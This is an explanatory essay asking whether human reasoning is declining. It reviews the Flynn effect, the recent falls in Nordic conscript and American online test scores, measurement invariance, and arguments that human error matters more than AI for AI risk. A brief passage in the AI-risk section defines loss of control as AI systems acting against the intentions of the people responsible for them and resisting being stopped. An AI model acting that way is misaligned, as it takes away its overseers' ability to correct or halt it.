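# Is human reasoning declining, and does it matter for managing AI risk?

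## What does it mean to say that human reasoning is getting worse?

To say that human reasoning is getting worse is to say that people today think less well than an earlier generation did. Journalists, educators and some scientists say this, citing test scores, reading habits, the use of artificial intelligence (AI) tools and the conduct of public life. In debates about AI, some writers conclude from it that people should worry less about the machines and more about themselves. For most of the twentieth century, however, scores on intelligence tests rose. James Flynn, a researcher at the University of Otago, found gains of about three points a decade in more than two dozen countries, according to Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* The rise is now called the Flynn effect.

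### The claim in public

Lane Brown, a feature writer, argues in New York magazine's *A Theory of Dumb* (2025) that "the world is dumber, and we all know it." His main evidence is an analysis by Elizabeth Dworak, now at Northwestern University, of 394,378 intelligence tests that Americans took between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on three kinds of question and rose on a fourth, which asks people to mentally rotate three-dimensional objects. Brown adds that scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, are at their lowest in more than 30 years and that more than a quarter of American adults read at the lowest level of proficiency. He also cites voters who cannot name their representatives, perhaps a quarter of the electorate, and investors who bid up unrelated chicken companies by as much as 30 percent after the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia ate at a Korean fried-chicken restaurant.

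Brown is more careful than his refrain suggests. Dworak told him that "we can't exactly say that people are getting dumber", only that scores in certain categories had gone down. She also told him that her data came from voluntary, unsupervised online tests. Brown adds that foolish opinions used to reach only a family or a bowling team, while anyone with a phone can now read those of hundreds of strangers. People may therefore encounter more bad reasoning than they did in 1990 even if it has not become more common.

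Other recent statements are blunter. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, the neuroscientist and educator Jared Cooney Horvath claimed that literacy, numeracy, attention and "higher-order reasoning" had declined among children in much of the developed world over two decades. He told senators at the Commerce Committee's *Plugged Out* (2026) hearing in January that "our kids are less cognitively capable than we were at their age", a line repeated in news reports such as FOX 13 News' *Doctors warn Senate that Gen Z cognitively underperformed previous generation*. His references support him unevenly. One of the five works he cites for stagnation or decline is a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) of attention tests, and its title refers to evidence for "better test performance" between 1990 and 2021.

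### Three claims under one name

Brown's examples concern three claims: that the average person reasons less well than before, that people have lost particular skills, and that groups and institutions make worse decisions. Any one could be true while the other two were false, so each needs its own evidence.

Evidence about the average person's reasoning has to come from tests. Researchers would need to give the same questions to comparable samples of the same ages in different years, and score the answers on one fixed scale. They would also need several kinds of test, since a fall on one kind may reflect only a change in what schools teach. Dworak's analysis is of this general type, but volunteers who found a test online in 2018 may differ from those who found it in 2006.

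A skill is something a person has learned to do and can lose through lack of practice. A clerk who gave up long division when calculators arrived has lost a skill but may draw inferences as well as before. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use a tool to do mental work they would otherwise do themselves, and deskilling when people lose a skill because a tool or another person now does the work. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The End of Reading Is Here*, makes a claim about skill when he discusses Americans who read fewer books and struggle more with complex texts. Much of the recent reporting on AI is also about skill. South China Morning Post's *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026) describes a study of 1,222 people, still under peer review, in which AI tools improved people's performance on arithmetic or reading exercises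 but left them with worse results, and less willing to keep trying, once the tools were gone. Taking the tool away is the right kind of test for a lost skill. A fuller test would also measure whether the skill comes back with practice, because a skill that returns in a week is a much smaller loss than one that does not. The science journalist Meghan Rosen (2026) also separates skill from ability in *Is AI making us dumber?*, answering "maybe not" to the question in her title but adding that skills are at risk.

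Some claims about decline fall between ability and skill. In *Have Humans Passed Peak Brain Power?*, the columnist John Burn-Murdoch (2025) cites a dictionary definition of intelligence as "a capacity to understand" and asks what happens if people become less able to apply the capacity they have. He grants that the biology of the brain has not changed. On his account, the decline would appear as poor concentration and weaker verbal and numerical reasoning, and we could not tell from a test score alone whether a person lacked the ability or failed to use it.

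Claims about groups and institutions concern collective judgement, meaning the quality of the decisions they and whole societies reach. Test scores are weak evidence about it. Able people may decide badly on a committee if they fear its chairman, while a procedure that makes jurors hear both sides may help an ordinary jury decide well. Brown describes in New York magazine how Dworak's own paper was misunderstood. A parenting website reported her findings with some care, under a headline suggesting that falling scores might not be a bad thing. The television host Tucker Carlson cited the website. Viewers then took Dworak to be saying that falling scores were good, and some wrote to call her despicable. The public could be misled in this way without anyone involved being less intelligent than earlier generations.

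The claim about institutions is the hardest of the three to test. Finding out whether collective judgement has declined would require assessing decisions from different periods against what the decision-makers could have known at the time. Outcomes alone are misleading because they also depend on luck. The problems also change, so a government that handled a pandemic poorly in 2020 may have faced a harder task than one that handled a drought well in 1950.

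### Reasoning, intelligence and judgement

Reasoning ability is how well a person draws sound conclusions from information. For example, someone who knows that every key on a ring opens a door in one building can conclude that a particular key on the ring opens a door there, without trying it. Tests measure parts of this ability with number series, visual puzzles and verbal problems. Intelligence is a broader, looser term that also covers learning, understanding and dealing with unfamiliar problems, and people still disagree about its definition. A century ago, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." In *IQ Scores Are Falling But, No, We’re Not Growing More Stupid*, the journalist Stuart Jeffries (2026) argues from the circularity of this remark that the tests may be a hopeless proxy for real-life thinking and reward whatever a society happens to value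 at the time. That goes further than Boring's remark, because a test can measure something imperfectly and still detect a change in it.

Psychologists take the tests seriously partly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. General intelligence, or *g*, is the statistical factor that summarises this pattern. Researchers don't observe *g* directly but calculate it from the correlations between tests. A fall in *g* alone would tend to lower all the scores together. In Dworak's data, three kinds of score fell and a fourth rose, so something more specific than *g* must have affected at least one of them.

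Rationality is the disposition to form beliefs on evidence and to choose what serves one's aims. An intelligent person can lack it. For example, people think better of food labelled "95% fat-free" than of the same food labelled "5% fat". Psychologists call this error the framing bias, and a high IQ does little to protect against it, according to a BBC Future extract in Slashdot's *IQ Test Scores Increased For a Century. But Did it Help?*. A population's IQ scores could therefore rise for decades while people made this mistake as often as before.

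Judgement is deciding what to believe and do when the evidence is incomplete and aims conflict. A doctor needs it to choose between a risky operation and a slow disease, as does a minister who must act before all the facts are known. It draws on reasoning ability, rationality, experience, knowledge of the subject and a sense of which aims are worth pursuing. High test scores do not guarantee good judgement. Jeffries recalls that American psychologists tested senior Nazis before the Nuremberg trials and recorded an IQ of 143 for the economics minister Hjalmar Schacht and 138 for Hermann Göring.

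### How an IQ score works

An IQ score places a person relative to a reference population. It does not count units of intelligence in the way that a scale counts kilograms. The publisher of a test first gives it to a large sample of people chosen to resemble the population. Suppose that the test has 80 questions and that people in the sample get 40 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.) The publisher then sets the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points:

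IQ = 100 + 15 × (number right − 40) / 10

A person with 50 right answers scores 115, and a person with 60 scores 130. Because the scores closely follow the normal curve, about 68% of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2.3% score above 130.

Now suppose that a generation later the average has dropped to 36 right answers, with the same spread. Publishers renew their scales every decade or so, as New York magazine notes. The new scale sets the new average at 100, so the published scores don't show the fall. A person with 50 right answers now scores 121 instead of 115. Scores set against each year's own population therefore cannot by themselves show change over time, because their average is always 100. To see the fall, researchers have to apply the old scale to the new answers, which gives an average of 94.

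A shift of that size has larger effects at the extremes. If the whole curve moved down by six points, the share of people above 130 on the old scale would fall from 2.3% to 0.8%, and the share below 70 would rise from 2.3% to about 5.5%. But an average can also fall while some parts of the population improve, as Jeffries observes.

To track changes in reasoning, researchers can give the same questions to people in different years, or have one group of people take both the old and the new version of a test. Either way, the test must measure the same thing in the same way in the groups or years compared, a condition called measurement invariance. Jeffries gives an example from British schools where this condition wasn't met. One IQ question asked children to identify a tap, and some Black children had trouble with it because their families came from parts of the Caribbean where the word is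 "pipe". For them, the question measured familiarity with British usage instead of vocabulary. Comparisons between decades can have the same problem. If a word in a test has gone out of fashion, young people's scores can fall even if their reasoning is as good as ever.

### Birth cohorts and ageing

Horvath's sentence about "our kids" compares birth cohorts, which are groups of people born in the same year or span of years. A fair comparison measures both cohorts at the same age. Ageing is a different change, which happens within a single life. The two are easy to confuse in a survey taken on one day. If 70-year-olds score lower than 30-year-olds, they may have lost ability as they aged, or they may have scored lower all along because they had less schooling.

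Researchers separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations by following one cohort over time or by comparing several cohorts at the same age. Staff, Hogan and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual engagement and cognitive ability in later life*, followed 498 people who were all born in 1936 and had taken part in a Scottish survey as children in 1947, so differences in birth year could not be mistaken for ageing. The economist Uwe Sunde and his co-authors compared cohorts at the same age and found, as LMU's *Better than our predecessors* reports, that the average cognitive capacity of today's 30-year-olds is higher than that of 30-year-olds a century ago. A person may do worse at 60 than at 30 and still belong to a cohort that outperforms the one before it.

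People also peak at different ages on different tasks, and Scientific American's *When Does Intelligence Peak?* quotes research that found no age at which they peak on all of them. As a country's population grows older, its average adult could therefore do worse on tests that favour the young, even if every new cohort were as able as the last.

### AI risk and the argument from decline

AI risk covers several ways AI systems may contribute to harm. Misuse is harm that people use AI to cause, such as when a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent messages or break into a computer network. Accidents are unintended harms, such as when a system misreads a scan or a company gives it work that it cannot do reliably. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and cannot easily be stopped. How serious any of these could become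 depends partly on AI capability, which means what AI systems can do, regardless of what people use them for.

Some writing about AI assumes that human reasoning is declining. In The Argument's *You have 18 months*, Thompson is much more concerned about "the decline of thinking people" than about the rise of thinking machines. In *Will superstupidity be as dangerous as superintelligence*, the futurist Roger Spitz (2026) compares human "superstupidity" with superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people. Superstupidity, as he uses the term, includes trusting AI too much and believing that it can replace one's own understanding. This is closely related to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A GovTech news story presented superstupidity as the warning of a whole Elon University report, but Spitz's essay is one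 of more than 200 in that report, for which the university surveyed 386 experts.

Spitz asks whether human failings could be as dangerous as superintelligence. Others, such as Arab News' *The real danger isn’t AI, it’s human stupidity* and Evan Liu's student essay *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender* (2026), make the stronger claim that the danger lies in people and not in AI. On this view, people judge badly and are getting worse at it, and AI does harm when people build it carelessly, use it for bad ends or trust it too much.

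The premise that people are getting worse can refer to any of the three claims about decline, and writers mean different things by it. Spitz fears that people will lose skills by delegating decisions to algorithms. Open Forum's *AI's threat to "judgment capital"* is about the capacities that both institutions and individuals need for sound judgement. Horvath's testimony, if it is right, would support a version of the premise about the average child.

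## Why did intelligence-test scores rise in the twentieth century?

### A forecast of decline

In the 1930s the psychologist Raymond Cattell forecast that the average intelligence of the British would fall. He had tested children in an industrial city and a rural area and found that those with lower scores tended to come from larger families. According to an article in The Spectator (1937), his calculation assumed that people with low test scores have more children and that children inherit most of their ability. If so, each generation would include a larger share of children from less able families, and the average would drop by about one IQ point every ten years. The article also included predictions that school attainment would fall by about six months in a generation and that "escapist" best sellers and films would crowd out serious novels and plays.

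Many of Cattell's colleagues shared the worry. Godfrey Thomson, a professor of education at Edinburgh, called the difference in birth rates "the most important social problem we have with us today" (Deary, 2013, *An intelligent Scotland*). Woodley (2012) puts the early predictions of decline at up to 1.5 points a decade.

Two surveys in Scotland made it possible to check the forecast. On 1 June 1932, schools gave one of Thomson's tests to 87,498 children born in 1921, about 95% of the schoolchildren in that age group. On 4 June 1947, they gave the same test to 70,805 children born in 1936. Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947* gives the average scores as 34.5 out of 76 in the first survey and 36.7 in the second. Woodley reports the rise as about 2.3 IQ points, but that figure is the difference in marks on the test. The Eugenics Society, which had good reason to expect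 a fall, helped to pay for the second survey. Cattell then repeated his own study, and Woodley reports that English ten-year-olds in 1950 averaged 1.2 points more than those in 1936.

Cattell's premises implied a fall in scores only if nothing else that affects scores changed. His data on families were also weak. A survey of schoolchildren leaves out adults who had no children, so it cannot show how many children people of low ability have on average. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* calls this way of inferring parents' fertility "deeply problematic". Thomson did not think the Scottish result settled the matter. He suspected that the public's growing familiarity with mental tests had raised the scores and perhaps hidden a real decline. He had grounds for this suspicion, since his own research group once sent out more than a million tests in a year.

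### How Flynn found the rise

Several researchers noticed rising scores over the next decades, but most blamed errors in sampling or in the tests. In *Searching for Justice* (1999), Flynn describes how he came to take the rise seriously. In the early 1980s he was reading IQ test manuals, in which publishers reported studies of people who had taken both a new test and an older one. Every group scored higher on the older test. For example, children who averaged 100 on the 1972 revision of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) averaged 108 on the original, whose scale was based on a sample from 1947 and 1948.

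The same children took both tests, so the gap had to come from the two reference samples. The children matched the average child of 1972 but scored eight points above the average child of 1947–48. The average must therefore have risen by about eight points in 25 years, at least among white Americans, who made up the samples.

Flynn went on to collect 73 such studies, with 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48. White Americans had gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year, the source of the familiar figure of three points a decade. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who regarded the tests as measures of *g*, asked for better evidence: mass testing instead of small samples, tests that had stayed the same, adults at their peak, and tests with little school content. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person picks the shape that completes a pattern, met the last requirement. Both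 men expected little or no gain on it. But military records from the Netherlands, Belgium and Israel, which covered nearly all young men, showed gains of 18 to 20 points in a generation, among the largest on any test.

### How large was it?

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled 271 samples with almost four million people from 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores on whole test batteries rose by 2.8 points a decade. Scores on tests of fluid intelligence, which require reasoning but little prior knowledge (continuing a number series, for instance), rose by 4.1, and scores on spatial tests rose by 3.0. Scores on tests of crystallised intelligence, which draw on knowledge such as vocabulary, rose by 2.1. Adults gained more than children.

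The rate of increase varied by period and country. Scores rose by about 0.72 points a year between the world wars but by only 0.21 during the Second World War. After the mid-1980s, fluid scores still rose by 0.22 points a year, while crystallised scores almost stopped rising. In the earlier studies that Pietschnig and Voracek review, gains were strongest in Austria, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands and Spain. They were weaker in Australia, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and had apparently ended in Norway and Sweden.

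American children's gains on the parts of the WISC also differed widely. Flynn, in *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, a lecture, gives these figures for the years from 1947 to 2002, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15:

| Part of the test | What the child does | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Says how two things are alike | 23.9 |
| Coding | Matches symbols to a key at speed | 18.0 |
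| Block Design | Arranges blocks to copy a pattern | 15.9 |
| Comprehension | Explains everyday rules and situations | 11.0 |
| Vocabulary | Defines words | 4.4 |
| Arithmetic | Solves spoken sums | 2.3 |
| Information | Answers questions of general knowledge | 2.2 |

If only *g* had risen, scores would have risen most on the parts of the test most closely tied to it. Arithmetic, Information, Vocabulary and Similarities are all closely tied to *g*, yet children gained ten times as much on Similarities as on Arithmetic. Flynn compares this with a decathlon. Good sprinters also tend to be good high jumpers, so a statistician would find a general athletic factor. If young people then trained for little but the 100 metres, sprint times would improve over 30 years while high jumps stayed the same. The best athletes would still be above average at both events, and the statistician would still find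 the general factor. Mental skills can likewise correlate across people in any given year and still change separately over decades.

### Flynn's paradox

At three points a decade, scores rise by 30 points in a century. On today's scale, the average person of a century ago would therefore score

100 − 3 × 10 = 70.

Only about 2.3% of people now score below 70, roughly the point at which psychologists begin to consider diagnosing intellectual disability. Half of the earlier population would have scored below 70. Flynn puts the average in 1900 even lower, between 50 and 70. But people then ran railways and argued cases in court, and their contemporaries did not consider half of them disabled.

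Flynn checked the figures against everyday experience. British results on Raven's test implied that at least 70% of people born in the late nineteenth century would score below 75 on later norms. Jensen had written that a keen baseball fan with an IQ of 75 or below might not know how many players make up a team. Flynn asked whether anyone could believe that 70% of late nineteenth-century Britons were incapable of understanding the rules of cricket. He also imagined a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110, who would have been brighter than 75% of her senior students in 1952 but less bright than 75% of them in 1982. Flynn had noticed his own students becoming taller than he was over his career, but he doubted that Dutch teachers had noticed a similar change in intelligence.

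He argued that people had gained particular habits of thought. In his view, our ancestors reasoned mainly about concrete things. For example, they might reason that all toadstools are poisonous, this is a toadstool, so it is poisonous. Schooling and modern work taught later generations to use scientific categories and to reason about hypothetical cases. They learned to think of dogs and rabbits as mammals, although this is of little use to a farmer. The habit of classifying this way raises scores on Similarities, where a child who is asked how dawn and dusk are alike has to ignore what people do at those hours and see that both separate day from night.

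Flynn often illustrated the older way of thinking with interviews by Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist who visited villages in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932, as schools and collective farms were arriving there. Luria showed villagers drawings of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which one did not belong. A person with schooling usually removes the log, because the other three are tools. Many unschooled villagers wanted to keep all four, since a saw and a hatchet are no use without wood. Luria also told them that in the Far North, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. When he asked what colour the bears there were, some answered that they had not been there and could not say. Villagers with even a little schooling were much more likely to sort by category and reason from what he told them.

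An IQ test would have marked these answers wrong. But the villagers could reason well about wood and tools, and it was sensible not to vouch to a stranger for bears they had never seen. Their answers show how people can score very low and still manage their lives. However, Luria compared groups of people at one moment, in a society under political upheaval, so we cannot tell from the interviews how much of the rise in Britain or America came from the spread of abstract thinking. There is also evidence that schooling does not explain the whole rise. Pietschnig and Voracek point to studies that found gains in children too young for school, and strong gains that remained after researchers had allowed for differences in education.

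### Other explanations

Richard Lynn, a British psychologist, argued that better nutrition could account for at least 15 points of gain over 50 years. Better-fed children grow taller, and their brains may develop better too. Others point to better health, smaller families in which parents have more time for each child, or greater familiarity with tests.

Denmark has unusually full records for comparing some of these, because young men there take an intelligence test when they appear before a draft board. In *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues (2021) studied men born from 1940 onwards. They set the 1940 cohort's average at 100 and estimated an average of 108.9 for the 1980 cohort, after which scores declined. Across the same cohorts, men's average height rose from 175 to 180 centimetres and their median schooling from 9 to 11 years. The fertility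 rate rose to 3.0 children per woman in 1946 and fell to 1.5 by 1980.

Across cohorts, average scores correlated at 0.99 with schooling, 0.97 with height and −0.75 with family size. Together the three accounted statistically for 99.6% of the variation in the cohorts' averages. These figures are weak evidence of causation, because any two things that change steadily over the same 40 years will correlate closely. The number of Danish households with a television would probably have correlated with scores nearly as well. Hegelund and colleagues make the same general point, so they also compared individual men. Among individuals, scores correlated at 0.66 with schooling, 0.26 with height and only −0.06 with number of siblings.

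Schooling has the strongest support, but clever boys also stay at school longer, so some of the 0.66 correlation reflects the effect of intelligence on schooling. The 0.26 correlation with height doesn't rule out nutrition, because a man's height depends heavily on his genes as well as his diet. Family size has the weakest support. Among men born between 1940 and 1958, cohorts from larger families even had higher average scores. The spread of Danish scores also narrowed, from a standard deviation of 15 to 12.2, and earlier Danish studies had found the largest gains among the least able. We would expect both findings if better food, care or schooling had reached children who previously went without.

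Health explanations are also hard to prove. Krebs (2019), in *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence*, argues that the Scottish children of 1947 had absorbed less lead than those of 1932 because they lived in newer houses and drank more milk, whose calcium limits lead absorption. He adds that most of the Scottish gain came from girls, who trailed boys by less than a tenth of a mark in 1932 and led them by 1.8 marks in 1947. He argues that girls benefited more because they washed the lead-contaminated clothes of fathers who worked in shipyards. But nobody measured lead in either group of children, so this remains a hypothesis.

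Familiarity with tests probably explains a small part of the rise. People gain a few points the second time they take an IQ test, then less and less on later attempts. If practice had driven the rise, the gains should have shrunk as tests became common. Flynn observes that American scores rose steadily from 1932, before testing was widespread, and kept rising after testing had become unpopular. Dutch gains grew with each decade from 1952 to 1982. Video games and computers are also unlikely to be the main cause, since Raven's scores were already rising fast before television became common.

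Several causes may have reinforced one another. Twin studies suggest that genes account for much of the difference in IQ between people of the same generation, yet the rise was too fast to be genetic. Flynn reconciles these findings by proposing that a small change in surroundings can amplify itself, an effect psychologists call a social multiplier. If schooling makes people slightly better at abstract argument, their children and workmates hear more of it and improve too, which raises the level of later conversations. Pietschnig and Voracek think the social multiplier helps to explain why some kinds of score rose faster than others, but they attribute the overall rise mainly to improved living conditions, such as better nutrition and less disease. Researchers still do not agree on the causes. In *It Runs in the Family*, Wänström, O’Keefe and colleagues (2023) count more than a dozen plausible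 explanations and find weaknesses in each.

### When is a change in scores a change in ability?

All these explanations assume that the rise in scores reflects a change in ability. That assumption depends on measurement invariance, which holds when people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever year they take the test.

Suppose that researchers give the same 40-word vocabulary test to one sample in 1960 and another in 2010. One of the words is "counterpane", an old name for a bedspread. To check the word, the researchers compare people from the two samples who did equally well on the other 39 words. In 1960, 80% of them knew "counterpane", and in 2010 only 20% did. These people have equally good vocabularies as far as the other words can show, so the word itself has become harder. It costs the average person in 2010 0.6 of a mark. Five such words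 would cost 3 marks. If the standard deviation of the test is 6 marks, this amounts to

15 × 3 / 6 = 7.5 IQ points,

and the sample of 2010 appears to have lost 7.5 points without any loss of ability.

An item can also become easier. "Ecology" was a specialist's word in 1960, and by 2010 it was in every newspaper. A test with several words like it would show a gain even if people had become no better at learning words. In general, the change in a test's average has two parts:

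change in average score = effect of the change in ability + effect of the change in the test's difficulty for people of equal ability.

The two averages give researchers only the left side of this equation, so they cannot work out the size of each term on the right. For that they need the answers to individual questions, or at least the scores on separate parts of the test. They can then remove the items whose difficulty has changed and compare scores across years on the rest, provided enough items remain.

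Outdated words in a test can also hide a rise in scores. Flynn compared people's results on an old test with their results on a newer one. If the old test contained words that had gone out of use, those words lowered people's scores on it, and he would have underestimated the gain.

The gains as a whole fail the test of invariance, because scores on different parts of the tests did not move together as a change in the underlying factors would require. Flynn accepts this, citing 2004 work by Jelte Wicherts and colleagues, but denies that it makes the gains unreal. He thinks people did become better at finding similarities and solving unfamiliar puzzles, and that the mistake is to add these skills together and call the total intelligence. RIOT IQ (2025), a test publisher's website, says that a test can show which of two people is smarter if they take it in the same year, but not if they take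 it 30 years apart. That is too strict for a single skill whose questions have stayed equally difficult, but it is a fair warning about total IQ scores.

The same warning applies to falling scores. If people in 1920 were not really 30 points less intelligent, because the tests did not measure the same thing in their day, then a three-point fall on a later test does not by itself prove that young people reason less well. Researchers would first have to show that the questions had not become outdated.

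## Have intelligence-test scores been falling since the 1990s?

Average scores on some intelligence tests have fallen in several rich countries since the 1990s, a change called the reverse Flynn effect. The falls are small compared with the gains of the twentieth century, and their size varies by type of question. In the United States, an online survey found a fall, while comparisons of old and new tests found a small gain. The longest records come from the Nordic countries, where armies began testing most young men in the 1940s and 1950s.

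### Nordic conscripts

The Norwegian army's test has three timed parts: 54 questions on synonyms, 30 on arithmetic and 36 visual puzzles that resemble Raven's matrices. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) covers the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. The average rose at first, then declined among men born after 1975 (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*). Norwegians take the test at about 18 or 19, so the decline began around 1994, more than a decade before the first iPhone. Even the youngest men in the study took the test long before ChatGPT existed.

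Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, describe a sharp decline in arithmetic and vocabulary from the mid-1990s. They report that Storsve and colleagues, who studied the Norwegian scores in 2018, pointed to reliance on digital tools for calculation and to outdated words in the vocabulary test. Losing practice in a useful skill like mental arithmetic is a much greater loss than not knowing words that have gone out of use.

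In 2025, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree re-examined the Norwegian scores to check for measurement invariance, meaning whether the test measured the same abilities in the same way over time. According to Wahlkrantz and Melin, they concluded that changes in the test and "cognitive specialization", in which people become better at some mental tasks without improving at others, may explain the trends better than a change in intelligence does. Wahlkrantz and Melin add that a faulty comparison doesn't rule out a real decline. Ability may have fallen while the test was going out of date.

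Denmark has tested its conscripts on the same questions since 1957. Hegelund and colleagues, whose study covered 1,556,770 men, estimated that the gains shrank steadily before they turned into losses:

| Decade of birth | Estimated change in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 1940s | +3.8 |
| 1950s | +2.5 |
| 1960s | +1.3 |
| 1970s | +0.3 |
| 1980s | −0.6 |
| 1990s | −1.3 |

On these estimates, later cohorts of Danish men lost about two of the nine points that earlier cohorts had gained. But Hegelund and colleagues had complete scores only for men born from 1940 to 1958 and from 1987 onwards. They estimated scores for the years between by fitting a smooth curve to the complete data, so the peak among men born in 1980 is an estimate.

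The real averages for men born in the 1990s also differ from the curve. They fell by 0.4 points between the 1990 and 1991 birth years and by 1.0 point between 1991 and 1992, then stayed level. The one-point drop came just as the draft board replaced its paper booklet with a computer. So large a drop in one year is more likely to come from the new format than from a sudden change in young men's ability.

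A second problem may have hidden a real fall. Danish men can avoid the draft board by sending in proof of a health problem, and the share who did so rose from 13% of men born in 1987 to around 20% of the youngest men. The exempted men tend to be worse off in ways that go with lower test scores. Suppose that the extra seven men in every hundred would have scored ten points below the rest. Leaving them out raises the average of the men who take the test by

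10 × 7 / 87 = 0.8 points,

which is nearly as large as the drop that came with the computers. The Danish records therefore show that the long rise ended, but they can't tell us precisely how far scores have fallen since. A lack of effort is an unlikely cause. Danish researchers whose work Wahlkrantz and Melin review found that less motivated men generally scored higher than more motivated ones.

In Finland, scores rose between 1988 and 1997 and then fell by 2.0 points by 2009, according to research by Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn cited in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023). The test covers words, arithmetic and visual patterns, and is given to men doing military service. Wahlkrantz and Melin found only one set of figures on its reliability. Published estimates of the share of Finnish men who serve range from about 33% to 88%,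 so it is hard to know whom the averages represent.

Dworak and colleagues also cite a review of nine studies that had found falls of 0.38 to 4.3 points a decade. The review included only studies that had found a fall, so we can't use it to estimate how common falls are. Swedish conscripts, for example, made large gains on visual and spatial tests from the 1970s to the early 1990s, while their verbal scores did not change.

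### An online survey of Americans

Many of the headlines about declining IQ came from the American study by Dworak and colleagues, which used the SAPA Project, a free online personality survey. Visitors receive feedback on 27 traits along with their ability scores (Northwestern University, *Americans IQ scores are lower in some areas higher in one*, 2023). Each visitor sees only a sample of the questions.

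The researchers compared people of the same age in different years. For example, they compared 25-year-olds who took the survey in 2006 with 25-year-olds who took it in each later year, and worked out the average yearly change. They did this separately for every age from 18 to 60. Their figures, converted here from standard deviations a year to IQ points a decade, average as follows:

| Questions | Years | Change per decade | Change after adjusting for education and gender |
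|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and number series (8 questions) | 2006–2018 | −1.8 | −2.9 |
| Matrix reasoning | 2006–2018 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Verbal reasoning | 2006–2018 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| Three-dimensional rotation | 2011–2018 | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| First three kinds together | 2006–2018 | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| All four kinds together | 2011–2018 | −1.4 | −5.1 |

Verbal reasoning scores hardly changed before adjustment, although New York magazine counted them among the falling scores. Even after adjustment, the fall did not reach three points a decade, the usual size of the Flynn effect, at any age. The fall on the series questions is also less clear than it looks, because with one question added, the average unadjusted score on them did not fall between 2011 and 2018.

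Scores fell fastest among the young. After adjustment, 18-year-olds' scores on the first three kinds of question fell by the equivalent of about five points a decade. This would be worrying if their scores were representative of all American 18-year-olds.

But the people in the study were volunteers who found the survey through search engines, social media and websites about personality. About 65% were women, their median age was 29, and 36% were attending college. The researchers removed people who said they had taken the survey before, but they couldn't correct for changes in who found it or how hard people tried. Visitors had come for a personality profile, so some may not have spent much time on reasoning questions such as number series.

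One measurable change was that later volunteers had more education. Since educated people tend to score higher, this should have raised the averages, which is why the falls become steeper after adjusting for education. However, the adjustment has its own problem, because a larger share of the population may now reach each level of education.

Suppose four people score 90, 100, 110 and 120, and only the top two go to college. The college group averages 115 and the others average 95. If the person who scores 100 also goes to college a decade later, the averages fall to 110 and 90, although no one's score has changed. Comparing students with students and graduates with graduates can therefore show a decline where none exists. The true trend among the volunteers may be closer to the unadjusted figures.

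In the last row of the table, the combined score for all four kinds of question fell by 5.1 points a decade after adjustment. This is also odd, because the score for any one kind fell much more slowly, and rotation scores rose. It may be partly because the survey scored each person by the share of correct answers among the questions they happened to answer. If later visitors received a larger share of hard questions, their combined scores would fall even if they were just as able. The scores for separate kinds of question are less prone to this problem, so they deserve more weight.

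A change in the volunteers doesn't easily explain the whole pattern, since it would have to lower number-series scores and raise rotation scores. A general loss of reasoning ability doesn't explain it either. Dworak told Northwestern University that people might just be getting worse at taking tests, "or specifically worse at taking these kinds of tests."

### Evidence against a general fall

A more representative comparison comes from the Wechsler tests, which psychologists give to one person at a time. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, used Flynn's method from the 1980s. In 2023, 186 Americans aged 16 to 90 took both the 2008 and the 2024 edition of the adult test, about four weeks apart on average. The order varied so that practice would not always favour the same edition. People again scored higher on the older edition, but the difference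 implied a gain of only 1.2 points a decade, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 in similar comparisons of the two previous editions.

A second group of 98 sixteen-year-olds took the 2014 children's test and the new adult test. The result was again 1.2 points a decade. Winter and colleagues regard the agreement as some confirmation, but two small samples can agree by luck. We can estimate the margin of error from the correlation between the tests. In the first group the correlation was 0.92. If each test has a standard deviation of 15, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of about

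15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.92)) = 6 points.

With 186 people, this gives a 95% margin of about 0.9 points either way. The two reference samples were about 15 years apart, so a rate of 1.2 points a decade means a total difference of nearly two points, which is larger than the margin. For the 98 sixteen-year-olds, whose scores correlated at 0.87, the margin is about 1.5 points and the total difference only about 1.2, so their result is compatible with no gain. Neither margin includes errors in the reference samples.

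The Wechsler comparison is still better evidence about Americans in general than the online survey. Its scale is based on 2,020 people whom the publisher chose to match the census by age, sex, ethnicity, education and region, whereas the survey accepted whoever arrived. However, the Wechsler IQ combines seven different tasks, including vocabulary, block patterns and matching symbols at speed, so gains on some could hide a fall on another. The pandemic also came between the two reference samples, so the study can't separate its effects from a longer trend. Finally, no one in either sample was younger than 16.

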